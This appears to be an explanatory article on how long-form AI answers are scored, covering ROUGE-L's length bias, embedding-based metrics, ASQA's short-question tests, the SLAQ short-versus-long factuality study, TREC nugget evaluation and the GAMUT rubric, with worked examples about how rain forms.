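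Short-answer datasets such as Natural Questions also have overlap between their training and test questions. A program that has memorised a short answer can at least give the right name, and the evaluator can drop the repeated questions once they are found. In ELI5, the repeats also undermined the purpose of the test, which was to see whether a system could find documents and explain their contents. Krishna and colleagues recommended that dataset makers search for paraphrases automatically and have people confirm them, or hold out entire subjects, such as sport, for testing.

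### Why paragraphs make matters worse

People who answer the same SQuAD question mostly choose the same words, so their token F1 is 86.8%. On ELI5, the closest pair among about 12 human answers to a question reached only 29.5%, while a random training answer scored 17.8%. The 2021 system scored 25.6%, about two-thirds of the way across the 12-point gap between an irrelevant answer and the best human match. For the ELI5 question "What causes traffic?", one good answer might describe how a driver's braking spreads backwards through a line of cars, and another might explain why people keep choosing the same road. Both would be correct, but they would share few words beyond "cars" and "the".

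Under this formula, adding words to an answer can raise its score. Suppose a program adds one word to an answer with score F. The denominator, m + n, grows by 1. If the new word has probability q of extending the common subsequence, the numerator, 2L, grows by 2q on average. The score therefore rises on average whenever q is more than F/2. For an answer at 0.24, about the 2021 system's score, a word needs only a 12% chance of matching, and common words such as "the" and "of" may well match that often.

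Krishna and colleagues measured the effect by cutting off their system's answers partway through:

| Share of the answer kept | Tokens | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 18 | 17.4 |
| One half | 93 | 23.4 |
| All of it | 187 | 24.4 |

The first 18 tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, usually not a complete thought, scored higher than RAG's full answers. Repeating those tokens to fill the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so most of the gain came from new words.

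Adding words to an answer eventually stops raising its score. When an answer is longer than its reference, L cannot exceed n, so the score cannot exceed 2n/(m + n), which falls as the answer grows. Xian and colleagues found that longer answers scored lower in their datasets, the opposite of the ELI5 result. Either way, part of the score reflects how close the answer's length is to the reference's, even though an explanation, unlike a correct span, has no natural length.

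### The case for overlap scores

A script can compute ROUGE-L for thousands of answers in the time a volunteer takes to compare one pair, so a developer can rescore a system after every small change.

Word-overlap scoring is also repeatable, but only if everyone uses the same software. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing citation text, reports that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised scores by about three points, mainly because one package reduced words to their stems by default and the other didn't. That is more than the gap between BART + DPR and a copied question. Published scores are therefore comparable only when papers name the package and settings.

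Fan and colleagues made a narrower claim, that ROUGE can usefully rank systems of the same general design. They did not think it could compare a system that writes its own text with one that copies sentences, and their results support this. Their best writing system scored 23.1 on ROUGE-L and their copying system 17.5, but when they checked a sample of answers against the supporting documents, 40% of the copied answers were accurate and only 19% of the written ones. Readers still slightly preferred the written answers, in 57% of comparisons, so the ROUGE-L ranking of those two systems did match reader preference. The ranking was much less reliable for a plain language model, whose explanation of how jellyfish live without brains included the phrase "it is a muscle and it is like a nerve". That model also outscored the copying system, although readers preferred every other system to it at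 least 91% of the time.

Overlap scores work best when the question leaves little room for different answers. For each of seven models, Xian and colleagues measured the rank correlation between ROUGE-L scores and human ratings of the model's answers, on the same scale as Kendall's tau. On WikiEval, where the questions have a definite factual answer, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.75, depending on the model. On ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, it was between −0.14 and 0.29. WikiEval had only 50 questions, but the difference is large, and it also helps explain why ROUGE suited summaries. A summary's content has to come from the document it summarises, while an answer to "What causes traffic?" isn't limited to one source.

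ROUGE-L is still in use. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) reports it, among other scores, for a system that answers questions from scientific papers, but cautions against reading it as a measure of retrieval. Two versions of the system searched for evidence in almost the same way, so any difference in their ROUGE-L scores came mostly from how they worded the final answer.

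### Comparing meanings instead of words

Krishna and colleagues suggested learned similarity measures as one possible fix. These use a language model to compare texts, so a paraphrase can earn credit.

BERTScore is based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context. Words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The calculation has three steps:

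1. For each word of the reference, find the most similar word in the answer, and average these similarities. This gives a recall.
2. Do the same for each word of the answer, looking in the reference. This gives a precision.
3. Take the harmonic mean of the two.

Zhang and colleagues used the reference "people like foreign cars" to illustrate the benefit of comparing words by their embeddings. ROUGE-L gives "people like visiting places abroad" a score of 0.44 and "consumers prefer imported cars" a score of 0.25, though the second is the paraphrase. Embeddings can match "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign".

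BERTScore should therefore raise the score of the answer about moist air, which was 0.18, but it probably raises the false answer's score too. If the other four words match almost perfectly and "sinks" has similarity s to "rises", the false answer scores about (4 + s)/5, which is higher than ROUGE-L's 0.80 whenever s is above zero. It probably is, because opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors, makes this point about "great" and "terrible".

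BARTScore uses probability. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, started from the idea that if two texts have the same content, a model that reads one should find it easy to generate the other. BART is a language model that reads one text and writes another. BARTScore adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that BART gives to each word of the second text:

BARTScore = Σ log p(word t | earlier words, the other text)

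The direction of the calculation determines what BARTScore measures. The probability of the answer given the reference works like precision, because it falls when the answer adds content the reference doesn't suggest. The probability of the reference given the answer works like recall. An evaluator can also replace the reference with a source document to estimate whether a summary is faithful to the source. BARTScore beat the best existing measures in 16 of 22 tests.

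Those tests covered summaries, translations and sentences generated from data, and BERTScore's covered translations and image captions. In all of these tasks, the input largely determines what a good output should contain. On long-form answers, BERTScore had similar strengths and weaknesses to ROUGE-L. In Xian and colleagues' study, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 on WikiEval and from −0.10 to 0.26 on ANTIQUE. When Xu and colleagues tested both measures, neither reliably predicted experts' preferences. A measure that compares meaning better can recognise the same explanation in different words, but it still gives a low score to a good explanation that the reference leaves out.

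### Controls to run before trusting a score

Krishna and colleagues' trivial answers take almost no effort to produce, and an evaluator can use them to check any automatic measure, including a judge model.

The simplest baseline is the question itself, repeated until it is about as long as a typical answer. It gives the asker no new information, so its score is what a system can get just by staying on topic. On the ELI5 validation questions, this baseline scored 20.0, and the leading system scored 24.4, only 4.4 points higher.

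The evaluator should also score a real answer to a different question, which has the style and length of an answer but the wrong content. Such an answer scored 16.2 on ELI5, so any system near that level may have learned only how Reddit answers sound. Scoring a human answer the same way gives a figure for the top of the scale. If people clearly prefer the human answer but the measure ranks it below the system, the measure is at fault.

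To test whether a system uses the documents it retrieves, the evaluator should replace them with documents from a different question and score the new answers. If the score falls, the documents mattered. If it doesn't, either the system ignored them or the measure can't detect the difference, and a second check is needed to tell which. Krishna and colleagues measured what share of the nouns and numbers in each answer appeared in the retrieved passages but not in the question. The share was 34.4% with the real passages and 31.7% with random ones, which suggested that the system was ignoring the passages.

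Finally, the evaluator should rank the answers by word count and compare that ranking with human judgements to see how well length alone predicts them. On Xu and colleagues' expert data, choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts more often than ROUGE did.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting wrong answers to short questions, describes what can happen when researchers skip this check. Earlier work had often counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.3. With a three-word reference, no answer longer than 17 words can reach 0.3, even if it contains the full reference. In the study, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were right. Several detection methods gave scores that closely tracked answer length, so they seemed good at finding errors. On one dataset, one method had an 85% chance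 of ranking a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one when answers were labeled with ROUGE-L, but only 58% when they were labeled by a judge model. Guessing would give 50%. For one of the two models tested, the average length of several sampled answers did almost as well as the best detector (71% against 73%).

None of these controls would detect the "sinks" problem, because a false answer can be on topic and of ordinary length. To test for it, an evaluator can take good answers, replace one key word in each with its opposite, and measure how much the score drops.

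## Testing long answers with short questions

One way to grade a long answer is to write several short questions that a good paragraph should enable a reader to answer, then score the paragraph by how many the reader can answer correctly from it. A short question can catch a single wrong word. If the paragraph says "warm air sinks and cools" and the reference answer to "What does warm air do?" is "rises", the paragraph gets no credit for that question. Evaluators also already grade short answers fairly well.

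### How ASQA works

"Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two right answers, because a revolution that year replaced one king with another. Someone who asks the question probably doesn't know this, and a bare list of two names would puzzle them. For *ASQA* (Answer Summaries for Questions which are Ambiguous), Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) collected paragraph-long answers to questions of this kind.

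The researchers started from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset whose annotators had split ambiguous questions into precise ones, each with its own short answer. They dropped 417 questions that split into more than six, which seemed too many for one coherent paragraph, and another 474 because their own annotators doubted the splits. That left 6,316 questions. The 27 annotators, whom the researchers had trained and tested, saw the ambiguous question, the precise questions with their short answers, and relevant Wikipedia passages. The annotators had to write a fluent paragraph that contained every short answer and explained why there was more than one.

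The paragraphs average 65 words. When two annotators answered the same question, their paragraphs scored 49.6 on ROUGE-L against each other, compared with 16.9 for pairs of ELI5 answers. Some of this agreement comes from the list of short answers both annotators saw.

Scoring a system's paragraph takes four steps:

1. Check whether each short answer appears in the paragraph as a string. The share that appears is called STR-EM.
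2. Give the paragraph to a reading-comprehension model trained on SQuAD 2.0, ask it each precise question, and compare the span it returns with the short answer by token F1. The average is Disambig-F1.
3. Compute ROUGE-L against the two human paragraphs and keep the higher score.
4. Combine the results of steps 2 and 3 into an overall score, DR.

For N ambiguous questions, where question k splits into n<sub>k</sub> precise ones, the formulas are:

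STR-EM = (1/N) Σ<sub>k</sub> (1/n<sub>k</sub>) Σ<sub>i</sub> [1 if short answer i is in paragraph k, otherwise 0]

Disambig-F1 = (1/N) Σ<sub>k</sub> (1/n<sub>k</sub>) Σ<sub>i</sub> F1(span returned for precise question i, short answer i)

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

DR is the square root of ROUGE-L times Disambig-F1, so a low score on either one lowers it. Copying the question eight times scored 15.3 on ROUGE-L but only 0.2 on Disambig-F1, for a DR of 1.5. On ELI5, the same method had beaten two published systems.

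One question in the dataset is who won the mayoral race in St Petersburg, Florida. Its precise versions cover 2017 (Rick Kriseman), 2013 (Kriseman again) and 2009 (Bill Foster). A system that Stelmakh and colleagues tested wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, that Rick Baker won in 2017, and then that Kriseman beat Baker in 2017. This answer gets an STR-EM score of 2/3 because it includes Kriseman's name, although it contains nothing about 2013. If the reading model returns "Rick Kriseman" for 2017 and no answer for the other two years, Disambig-F1 is 1/3, and with a ROUGE-L of 0.40 the DR would be 0.37. If it returns "Rick Baker" for 2017, it still gets 0.5 for that question because the two men share a first name.

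Neither measure penalizes the invented election. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that both measure only recall, so extra false content lowers a system's score only if it reduces ROUGE-L or causes the reading model to answer incorrectly.

### How closely the scores follow human judgement

To check the measures, the researchers compared six sets of answers to 45 questions, two at a time, without knowing which system or person had written them. The last column shows the percentage of comparisons each set won, with ties counting as half a win. T5 is a language model from Google.

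| Source of the answers | Words | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR | Human overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, from memory | 63 | 33.5 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 21.1 |
| One Wikipedia passage, copied whole | 197 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 37.8 |
| T5 with one passage | 63 | 40.3 | 21.2 | 29.2 | 41.1 |
| T5 with five passages | 72 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| People who searched for themselves | 74 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
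| People who had the short answers | 65 | 49.4 | 77.4 | 61.8 | 88.9 |

The human overall score had a linear correlation of 0.82 with ROUGE-L, 0.93 with Disambig-F1 and 0.95 with DR. The researchers also counted how many of the precise questions each response answered, and that count had a correlation of 0.99 with Disambig-F1.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on six data points and the two human rows score far above the others on nearly every measure. Disambig-F1 ranks the three rows that used Wikipedia passages in the reverse of the human order. Those rows differ by about five points or less, which is too little to rank them reliably with 45 questions. The study therefore shows that the measures separate good answers from poor ones, but not that they separate two similar systems.

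Copying in more text also raises Disambig-F1. An answer made of five whole passages scored higher on it than answers written by people who had done their own searching. This is the main reason to keep ROUGE-L in the formula, since ROUGE-L penalizes an answer that is much longer than the reference.

The reading model's mistakes lower every score. The paragraphs in the last row contain 98.4% of the short answers word for word, and in the sample of 45 the researchers could answer 94.3% of the precise questions from them. The reading model scored only 77.4, so even a perfect paragraph would fall well short of 100.

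### Later tests with the same design

Recent tests have mostly replaced the reading model with people or a judge model. *MIRA* (2026) and *Video-DeepResearch* (2026), which both describe programs that write research reports, have a judge read the whole report and answer "yes" if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. MIRA's judge answers "no" if the report contradicts the reference. Both methods give a long report one mark for one fact, so the score doesn't measure the rest of the text.

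The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the American standards agency NIST, used fuller versions of this kind of test in 2025. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes a task in which programs wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide how far to trust a news article. For each of 30 articles, assessors did their own research and wrote up to ten questions with short answers, with each question worth 4, 2 or 1 points. For an article in The Verge about a lawsuit against Apple, one four-point question was "What is The Verge?" Its three short answers covered the site's owner, political leaning and record on fact checks.

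An assessor then marked whether the report supported each short answer (1), partly supported it (0.5), contradicted it or did not mention it (both 0). If w is a question's weight and s is the average mark of its short answers, then

support score = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Suppose an article has three questions, worth 4, 2 and 1 points. The four-point question, about The Verge, has three answers. A report supports one of them and partly supports another, so s is 0.5. It also supports the only answer to the two-point question and contradicts the only answer to the one-point question. Its support score is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 0) / 7 = 0.57. A separate contradiction score, calculated the same way, is 1/7 = 0.14. If a report both supports and contradicts an answer, the assessor marks it as a contradiction. Under that rule, the paragraph that named two winners of the 2017 election would get no credit for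 2017.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with about 16 questions per report, close to the 14 or so in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025). The reports had to cite news stories, and an answer counted only if every document cited by its sentence fully supported that sentence. A program therefore got no credit for facts it remembered but did not document. Only 9,485 of the 24,399 sentences that assessors checked mentioned any of the expected answers. The other 61% may have been useful background or padding, and a coverage score doesn't separate the two, so the organisers also reported the share of sentences with full support.

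*SurveyBench* (2025) applies the idea to whole academic surveys. A model answers quiz questions on the subject using only the generated survey, and has to give the evidence for its answers.

### Four short questions about rain

The four key points for "Why does it rain?" convert easily into short questions:

| Short question | Accepted answer |
|---|---|
| What does moist air do? | rises |
| What does the water vapour condense on? | tiny particles |
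| How do the droplets grow? | merging, or ice crystals |
| What can no longer hold the drops when they fall? | rising air |

With string matching, answer A (half an explanation) scores 2/4 and answer B (the complete one) scores 4/4. These match the completeness scores they got when a person checked the key points. B's false sentence about tear-shaped raindrops doesn't lower its score because no question asks about shape. Answer C, the list of definitions, scores 1/4 because its description of snow as "ice crystals" matches the expected answer to the third question. A competent reading model should decline to answer that question from C, which would lower its score to 0.

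Now consider a new answer.

- Answer D: "Rain falls once the rising air can no longer hold the drops. Because they have fallen, the droplets grow by merging. Because they have grown, water vapour condenses on tiny particles. Because it has condensed, moist air rises and cools."

Answer D scores 4/4 by string matching, and a reading comprehension model could also find all four short answers in it. But each "because" in D reverses cause and effect, so a child who believed it would understand the whole process backwards.

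Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from texts like answer D. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had a language model retell them as if they had happened in the new order. Every event was still true, but the apparent causes changed. In one example, a man's violence seems to be a reaction to a woman's outing with somebody else, though the violence came first. A checker that splits a text into single facts and verifies each one had a 50.5% chance of scoring an honest summary above a shuffled one, no better than guessing. The best method tested, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, reached 64.2%. Fact-by-fact checkers verify statements instead of asking questions, but both approaches lose the order of events because they look at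 each fact separately.

An evaluator can test some of the order by asking about the links between steps. "What makes the vapour condense?" should yield "cooling" from answer B and something about grown droplets from answer D, so D would lose a mark. "Why can the air no longer hold the drops?" is harder because B never states the right answer, which is that they have grown too heavy. A human reader infers this from the order of the sentences, but a model that can only copy a span will find nothing to copy. A judge model could make the inference, but it might also fill in the link from its own knowledge of the weather and credit B with an explanation it does not contain.

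### Whether a short-answer score predicts the long answer

An evaluator could skip the long answer and run a short-question test such as SimpleQA if a model that answers short questions correctly also gets the same facts right in a long answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tests whether this holds, using a benchmark called SLAQ.

The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles in 15 subject categories, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions on different facts and one long question that asked for all five. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand, 3,000 short and 600 long, and found problems with 77. Sixteen models answered every long question and, separately, every short one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each fact was right in the short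 answer and in the long one.

Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, both in long answers and when they answered short questions one at a time. All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, the two answers matched on 73–78% of the facts. A match means that both answers were right or both were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. If the right dates are 264 to 241 BCE, for example, a short answer of "264 to 243 BCE" and a long answer that gives "264 to 241 AD" count as a match.

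Every model was wrong in both forms more often than it was right in both. Take a model within the reported ranges that gets 45% of facts right alone and 40% right in long answers, with 75% of verdicts matching. Those three figures fix the rest:

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong alone | 10% | 45% |

This model loses a third of the facts it got right alone (15 of 45) when it has to include them in a longer answer. The short and long verdicts agree on 75% of facts, compared with the 51% expected by chance (0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60), so kappa is about 0.49. Short answers are therefore a moderate guide to whether the same facts will be right in a long answer.

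Some of the mismatches are probably grading errors. The judge was right on about 92% of short answers and agreed with a human annotator on 94.8% of long ones. If the disagreements were judge errors that fell at random, a model whose short and long answers were always both right or both wrong would still appear to differ on about 12% of facts. The true mismatch rate would then be closer to 17% than 25%.

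In the long answers, models got 51.3% of the facts right when those facts came first in the question. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points with each later position, to 30.1% for the fifth. Errors also came in runs. After three wrong facts in a row, models got the next one right 24% of the time, compared with 45% when there was no run of errors and 57% after four right facts.

Each pattern also has a less interesting explanation. A model writing five questions about an article may start with the most obvious fact, so the fifth question would be harder even on its own. A model that has just got four facts right about a subject probably knows it better than one that has got three wrong. Shuffling the questions would test the first explanation. Varying the number of questions asked together would also help, as in *REST* (2025), which gives models up to 12 school maths problems in a single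 prompt.

The researchers also switched off parts of four small Qwen models in turn to find which parts the right answer depended on. These parts overlapped somewhat more between the two forms when a model got a fact right in both than when it was right in only one (0.316 against 0.272, where 1 is complete overlap). A classifier using six such similarity measures told the two cases apart 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

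*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found a larger gap between two ways of asking. A model that had learned countries' capitals only from plain statements completed such statements correctly 98.3% of the time, but it gave the right capital 0.2% of the time when the prompt was a list. Training it four times as long did not help. A model that had earlier practised on several forms of request scored 97.0% on the list.

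### Evidence from stronger models

SLAQ tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Its long questions also bundle separate facts, so they don't test explanation.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) provides evidence on parts of the question for stronger models. It tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with one correct long output, such as multiplying matrices or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. A script can mark each element by exact match, which avoids SLAQ's judge errors. Here too, models were more accurate early in the output than late. When 15% of the earlier elements were wrong, about half of the later ones were right.

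Amit and colleagues also tested whether early errors caused later ones. In the DNA task, they corrupted correct letters or fixed wrong ones among those a model had already written, then had it write the next letter again. Corrupting letters lowered the model's accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Each letter's partner depends only on that letter, so a harder stretch of the subject can't explain the result. Pairing letters is very different from recalling history, but the result makes it more believable that SLAQ's runs of errors are a real effect.

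Asking several questions at once may lower accuracy only slightly when a model doesn't have to rely on memory. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) reports on 14 models that answered questions about images. They got 62.8% right when asked one question at a time and 60.2% when asked several at once, and 12 of the 14 scored lower when asked several at once.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 leading 2025 models on short questions answered from memory and on long answers that had to stick to a supplied document. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores is 0.18, so the tests put 62 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order and 43 in opposite orders. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on the short questions and second to last on the long answers, while GPT-5 mini came 14th and seventh. Because one test rewards memory and the other fidelity to a text, the low tau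 doesn't show that length is responsible, but it does show that an evaluator can't use a memory test to choose a model for writing from documents.

None of these studies tests a leading model of 2026 on the same facts both alone and within a longer answer. Preparing such a test, at least, would not be expensive, since generating SLAQ's questions with o3-mini cost $18.57.

### Which questions the design suits

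Testing with short questions is enough when the answer is a set of separate facts that somebody can list in advance, such as who has held an office, when a law changed, or what a news site's owner and reputation are. The quality of a paragraph on such a subject depends mostly on whether it includes the facts and gets them right. The evaluator should still count contradictions, as the TREC assessors did, and set a length limit so that a program can't score well by copying whole pages.

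When an answer describes a process, the design checks the steps but not their order, as answer D shows. It also doesn't check whether an answer compares the options it describes. A paragraph on whether to heat a house with gas or a heat pump can answer short questions about the price and running cost of each without ever weighing one against the other. *ReportLogic* (2026) uses a separate rubric to grade how well a report's claims fit together, and found that judge models not specifically trained for this are easily influenced by surface features of the text.

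Testing long answers with short questions works worst when the original question is open-ended, such as "What causes traffic?" If the short question is about braking, a good answer about drivers' choice of road gets no credit, so the score depends on which causes the question writer thought of.

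## Deciding what a complete answer contains

In extractive reading comprehension, the makers of a test settle what a complete answer contains when they mark the correct span, such as "gravity". A long-form answer can be entirely true and still leave out important points, so someone has to decide what it should include before anyone can measure how much is missing. Evaluators who test answers with short questions make that decision when they choose the questions. A more direct way is to list the key points and check each answer against the list.

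### Facts an answer must contain

Key points entered question answering through the 2003 question-answering track at TREC. Its main task mixed three types of question, which the organisers scored separately before combining the scores, according to NIST's *Proceedings*. The 413 factoid questions each asked for one fact, such as whom Abraham Lincoln married, and the score was the share of responses that an assessor marked right. The 37 list questions each asked for several items of one kind. The 50 definition questions, such as "What is mould?", had no single string for the assessor to look for.

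The assessor therefore read all the programs' responses, along with the question writer's own research, and wrote a list of what the organisers called nuggets. A nugget was a fact that the assessor could mark as either present or absent. The assessor labelled some nuggets "vital", meaning that a good definition had to include them, and the rest "okay", meaning that they were optional. Finally, the assessor marked the nuggets that each response contained, whatever the wording.

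Recall was easy to define from these marks. Precision was harder, because nobody could say reliably how many facts a response contained in total. The organisers used length as a stand-in and gave each response an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contained. If a response contains r of the R vital nuggets and a optional ones, and is l characters long, then

recall = r / R

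allowance = 100 × (r + a)

precision = 1 if l is within the allowance, otherwise allowance / l

F = 26 × precision × recall / (25 × precision + recall)

This is a weighted version of the F1 used for short answers. The weight, β, is how many times more important recall is than precision. The organisers set β to 5, which gives the 25 (β²) and 26 (β² + 1) in the formula.

Suppose an assessor treats all four key points about rain as vital. Answer A, which stops halfway, has 73 characters, within its allowance of 200, so its precision is 1. Its recall is 2/4, and its F is 13/25.5 = 0.51. Answer B, the complete one, covers all four points in 211 characters and scores 1. Its false sentence about tear-shaped raindrops doesn't lower the score, because it only adds length and the answer is still within its allowance. Answer C, the list of definitions, has a recall of 0 and scores 0.

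With β at 5, padding barely lowers the score. If answer B ran to 1,000 characters, its precision would fall to 0.4, but its F-score would fall only to 0.95. Its F1 would fall to 0.57.

Optional nuggets increase an answer's allowed length but don't count toward recall, so a response containing only optional nuggets scores 0. If the assessor labeled how the droplets grow as optional, which answer A omits, its recall would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. If the assessor instead labeled condensation on particles as optional, which answer A includes, its recall would fall to 0.33.

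Factoid questions made up half of the final score, and the other two types made up a quarter each. One definition question therefore counted about four times as much as one factoid question, even though its score depended much more on an assessor's opinion.

### Lists written by language models

Writing nuggets by hand takes a lot of reading for every new question. In 2024, TREC started a track for retrieval-augmented generation, in which programs search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes how the track's organisers revived the 2003 method and used language models to write the nuggets and mark the answers. They called the software AutoNuggetizer.

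Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how it worked the following year. Each request was a few sentences long, and a program had at most 400 words to answer it. The limit does the job of the old length allowance. The evaluation took five steps:

1. Assessors graded documents from 0 to 4 for how much of the request they covered.
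2. Four language models each read every document graded 1 or higher and extracted candidate nuggets. GPT-4.1 then merged the four lists and removed duplicates.
3. The software labelled each nugget vital or okay.
4. GPT-4.1 read each answer next to the list and marked every nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer.
5. The software computed strict vital recall, the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supported.

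"Strict" means that partial support earns nothing. One request asked about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, culture and business. Five of its nuggets illustrate the scoring:

| Nugget | Label | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial | vital | full |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | vital | partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | vital | partial |
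| Sports foster social cohesion and identity | okay | full |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | okay | none |

Strict vital recall on these five nuggets alone is 1/3. Giving half credit for partial support would raise it to 2/3. The organisers also reported a more lenient measure, the share of the request's subtopics on which the answer fully supported at least one nugget. Here that is two of four, because the answer fully supports a nugget on pay and one on society in general, but none on culture or business.

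With all four rain points labelled vital, A scores 2/4, B 4/4 and C 0/4, matching the completeness figures from a human check. If an answer mentioned moist air rising but not cooling, a judge would probably call that partial support, which gets no credit under strict scoring.

When people edited the nuggets and marked the answers themselves, even the top program fully covered only 39% of the vital nuggets. A University of Glasgow team, whose two entries scored 22% and 9%, wrote in NIST's *Proceedings* for 2025 that its answers often addressed only part of the request.

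### How closely the software follows the assessors

For 2024, the software ranked programs almost as the assessors did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, which means it put about 93% of pairs in the same order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) quote this figure in *DoGMaTiQ* but caution that a contest with many weak entries produces a high tau, because weak programs are easy to tell from strong ones. In another comparison of automatic and manual assessment, tau was 0.89 over 75 systems but only 0.51 over the best 20.

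The published scores for 2025 have the same pattern. Upadhyay and colleagues list 20 entries that human assessors and GPT-4.1 each marked against the same human-edited nuggets. Of the 190 pairs of entries, 171 come out in the same order and 14 in opposite orders, with 5 ties, for a tau of about 0.83. But among the six entries that the assessors ranked highest, 4 of the 15 pairs are in opposite orders. GPT-4.1 also scored all 20 entries higher than the assessors did, by about nine percentage points on average, and the leader's score rose from 39% to 48%.

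The organisers found that automatic scores agreed least with manual ones when they automated everything, including the choice of relevant documents. Agreement improved with human relevance grades and improved further with human-edited nuggets.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement comes from the list and how much from the marking. Their software, DoGMaTiQ, writes each nugget as a question with one or more accepted answers. "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" then become one nugget that accepts either 305 feet or 93 metres, where a list of statements might count the height twice. It also sets whether an answer must give all of a nugget's accepted answers or just one. On the RAGTIME news reports, tau against the fully manual ranking was 0.58 when people wrote the lists and a model marked the reports. With DoGMaTiQ's lists and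 the same marking, it was 0.51. Most of the gap from perfect agreement was therefore present even with lists written by people.

### GAMUT: points with a structure

A flat list of facts can't fully describe a good answer. Any three or four sensible dishes may be enough to answer a question about which dishes use an ingredient, while an explanation of how rain forms should give the steps in order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to record such requirements while still giving the judge only simple checks. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question, about a plate of jollof rice, asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

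For each question, the researchers first describe a complete answer as a set of items. Each item has one of five types, and fixed rules turn it into yes-or-no checks:

| Type of item | Example | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | What the object in the photo is | One |
| Strict list, where the answer needs every member | The core ingredients of a dish | One per member |
| Flexible list, where the answer needs enough members but no particular one | Dishes that use an ingredient | One or two of the form "at least N of the following", plus extra credit for wider coverage |
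| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One for naming the other thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

Each item also belongs to a tier. Answer-Critical items are those a correct answer must contain, Valuable items noticeably improve it, and Context items are useful background. Secondary checks go one tier below the item they come from. For example, a flexible list of seven dishes in the top tier produces one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", which names all seven, and seven Valuable checks, one per dish. An answer that names two of the dishes and an answer that names five both pass the first check, but the second passes five Valuable checks instead of two. Naming other dishes doesn't affect the score. Lists of more than seven get a few higher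 thresholds instead of a check per member, so that a long list doesn't outweigh the rest of the rubric.

A judge model gives each check one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of each, the score for a tier is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Each contradiction subtracts two points from the numerator and counts as two checks in the denominator, so s ranges from −1, when the answer contradicts everything, to 1.

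If the four rain points are four checks in one tier, an answer that gets three right and omits the fourth scores 3/4 = 0.75. An answer that gets three right but says the moist air sinks scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.20. Strict vital recall would be 3/4 for both, and the error about sinking air would barely lower the second answer's ROUGE-L score.

GAMUT would treat the formation of rain as a process, which adds a check on the order of the steps. Answer D listed all four steps but had each one caused by the wrong neighbour, and it still got full marks on the short questions. Here it passes the four step checks and fails the order check. It scores 0.80 if the judge calls the order missing, and (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33 if the judge calls it contradicted, which seems the better reading. Oddly, the order check can also raise the score of an incomplete answer, because its wording doesn't penalise omitted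 steps. Answer A passes for having its two steps in order, so its score rises from 2/4 to 3/5.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three tiers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When a question has no checks in a tier, the researchers spread its weight over the others. Suppose the rain rubric had no Context checks and two Valuable checks, one for naming the particles as dust, salt or smoke and one for saying that a raindrop contains millions of cloud droplets. If the Context weight is shared in proportion to the other two weights, they become 2/3 and 1/3. Answer B passes every check in the top tier and neither Valuable check, so it scores 0.67.

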